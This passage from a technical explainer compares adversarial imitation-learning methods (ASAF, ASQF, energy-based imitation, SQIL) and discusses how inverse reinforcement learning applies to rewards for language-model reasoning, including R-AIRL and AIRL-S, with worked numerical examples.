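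The two methods start to differ later in the round. In states that only the old policy visited, the loss falls if the new policy acts differently from the old one. Behavioural cloning lacks this signal, but the signal doesn't indicate which action leads back to the expert's path. Barde and colleagues say that the single-step version avoids compounding errors because it also learns from generated data, but the formula shows that this protection is weak when each round is short.

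The experiments compared three versions of ASAF, which classify either whole trajectories, windows of 32 to 200 steps, or single steps. On simple control tasks with ten demonstrations, all three quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while GAIL and AIRL sometimes improved and then got worse. This stability is useful in practice because without a true reward, nobody can tell when to stop training.

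On simulated walking robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the whole-trajectory version learned poorly and the single-step version did well on every task. Fu and colleagues had found the same difficulty with GAN-GCL. The difficulty occurs here even without a separate cost network, which suggests that trajectory length is a large part of the problem.

The hardest test was Pommerman, a video game in which the agent must corner an opponent with bombs. All versions of ASAF beat GAIL and AIRL, but so did behavioural cloning. This result is not evidence that the adversarial part of ASAF was useful.

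A further variant, adversarial soft Q-fitting (ASQF), keeps AIRL's single-step discriminator with its learned function f. Instead of running reinforcement learning, it converts f into a policy by normalising over the actions:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(f(s,b))

where b runs over all the actions. The unwanted term log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)] is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels. In the fork example from the previous section, ASQF therefore reaches the correct 90% in one round, without AIRL's cycle.

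ASQF worked in environments described by two to eight numbers but failed in Pommerman, which takes 960. Barde and colleagues think the normalising sum is hard to learn because learning it requires examples of several actions in each state. The single-step version of ASAF, which has the normalisation built in, did better. This comparison suggests that the lack of normalisation in AIRL's discriminator hurts performance in practice.

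### Fixed energies and fixed rewards

Energy-based imitation learning avoids adversarial training between the two networks. It fits an energy function to the demonstrations, freezes it, and then uses it as the reward signal to train a policy by reinforcement learning. No discriminator has to be updated as the policy changes, and methods such as score matching can fit the energy without a generator.

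Freezing the energy reveals a mismatch between the reward and the learning objective that adversarial training partly masks. If the energy is fitted to single steps, the ideal reward is log ρ_E(s,a), and the policy matches the expert by maximising this reward plus the entropy of its state–action pairs. Standard reinforcement learning adds only the entropy of the actions. At the fork, the expert goes left 90% of the time, so both steps of the left route are nine times as common as those of the right route. The policy's odds of going left become 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, and no later update corrects this because the energy is frozen. An energy fitted to whole trajectories would give 90%.

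A frozen energy also can't be corrected when the policy exploits an error in it. This is probably why new policies trained on guided cost learning's finished cost did so much worse in the pouring experiment.

SQIL, a method that Barde and colleagues used for comparison, doesn't learn a reward. It gives every step in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every step of the policy a reward of 0, and trains on equal numbers of both. If a state–action pair occurs in both sets, its average reward is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is the output of a perfect ordinary discriminator. As the policy improves, more of the expert-like steps carry a reward of 0, and Barde and colleagues report that this can destabilise training enough to require early stopping.

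### Rewards for language-model reasoning

Language models seem well suited to the 2016 construction. A program can compute the probability of each token, and the environment is deterministic because the next state is the existing text plus the new token.

However, the density is unavailable if the demonstrations contain only answers. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the answer's probability is an average over every chain the model might have written. A real model has far too many possible chains to add up. Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 60% of the time and then gives a certain answer with probability 0.9, and follows another 40% of the time and gives the same answer with probability 0.1. The answer's probability is 0.58, but a calculation from the second chain alone would give 0.1.

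Two recent methods learn from answers alone, so they face this obstacle. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model against a critic that learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses the probability that a judge assigns to the reference as the only reward, and needs neither expert reasoning nor a program that checks answers. Both still train a policy against a learned reward, but neither could supply the special discriminator with the exact density of an answer.

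When the demonstrations include the reasoning, the density of a complete trace is easy to compute. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with such traces, in a method named R-AIRL after AIRL. It proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a group of reasoning traces for each prompt.
2. Traces that reach the expert's final answer join the expert's own traces as positive examples.
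3. Traces with a different answer become negative examples. In the warm-up phase, altered copies of the expert's traces do too.
4. The discriminator trains on both sets, and the model trains against the discriminator.

In the 2016 construction, every generated sample is a negative example, however good it is, so the discriminator's output ends up at 1/2. R-AIRL labels the model's correct traces as positive, so its discriminator can keep separating good reasoning from bad even after the model matches the expert. But the discriminator's log-odds no longer estimate log(p/q), and adding log q would not give the expert's density. The learned reward is closer to a judgement of correctness than to a maximum-entropy cost.

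AIRL-S (Jin et al., 2025) similarly relies on correctness. According to *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, it trains a reward for individual reasoning steps on traces filtered for correct answers, and combines this with a separate reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. Gains from such a method can't be credited to inverse reinforcement learning alone, because the answer checks add information that the demonstrations don't contain.

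AIRL's guarantee about transferable rewards doesn't apply to text either. Its proof requires shared predecessors to link all the states, but a text's only predecessor is the same text without its last token, so the only texts linked are those that differ in their last token alone. One could therefore move value between g and h separately after every prefix without changing the discriminator's output. Splitting the reward into g and h might still help in practice, but the proof gives no reason to expect that it would.

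Reusing a reward usually means something simpler for a language model than for a robot, such as choosing the best of several answers. *Escaping the Verifier* cites a 2025 study by Sun and van der Schaar, who found that an IRL-style classifier trained on expert demonstrations was an effective reward model for this purpose. They did not train the classifier and the language model against each other or test the classifier on tasks that require long reasoning.
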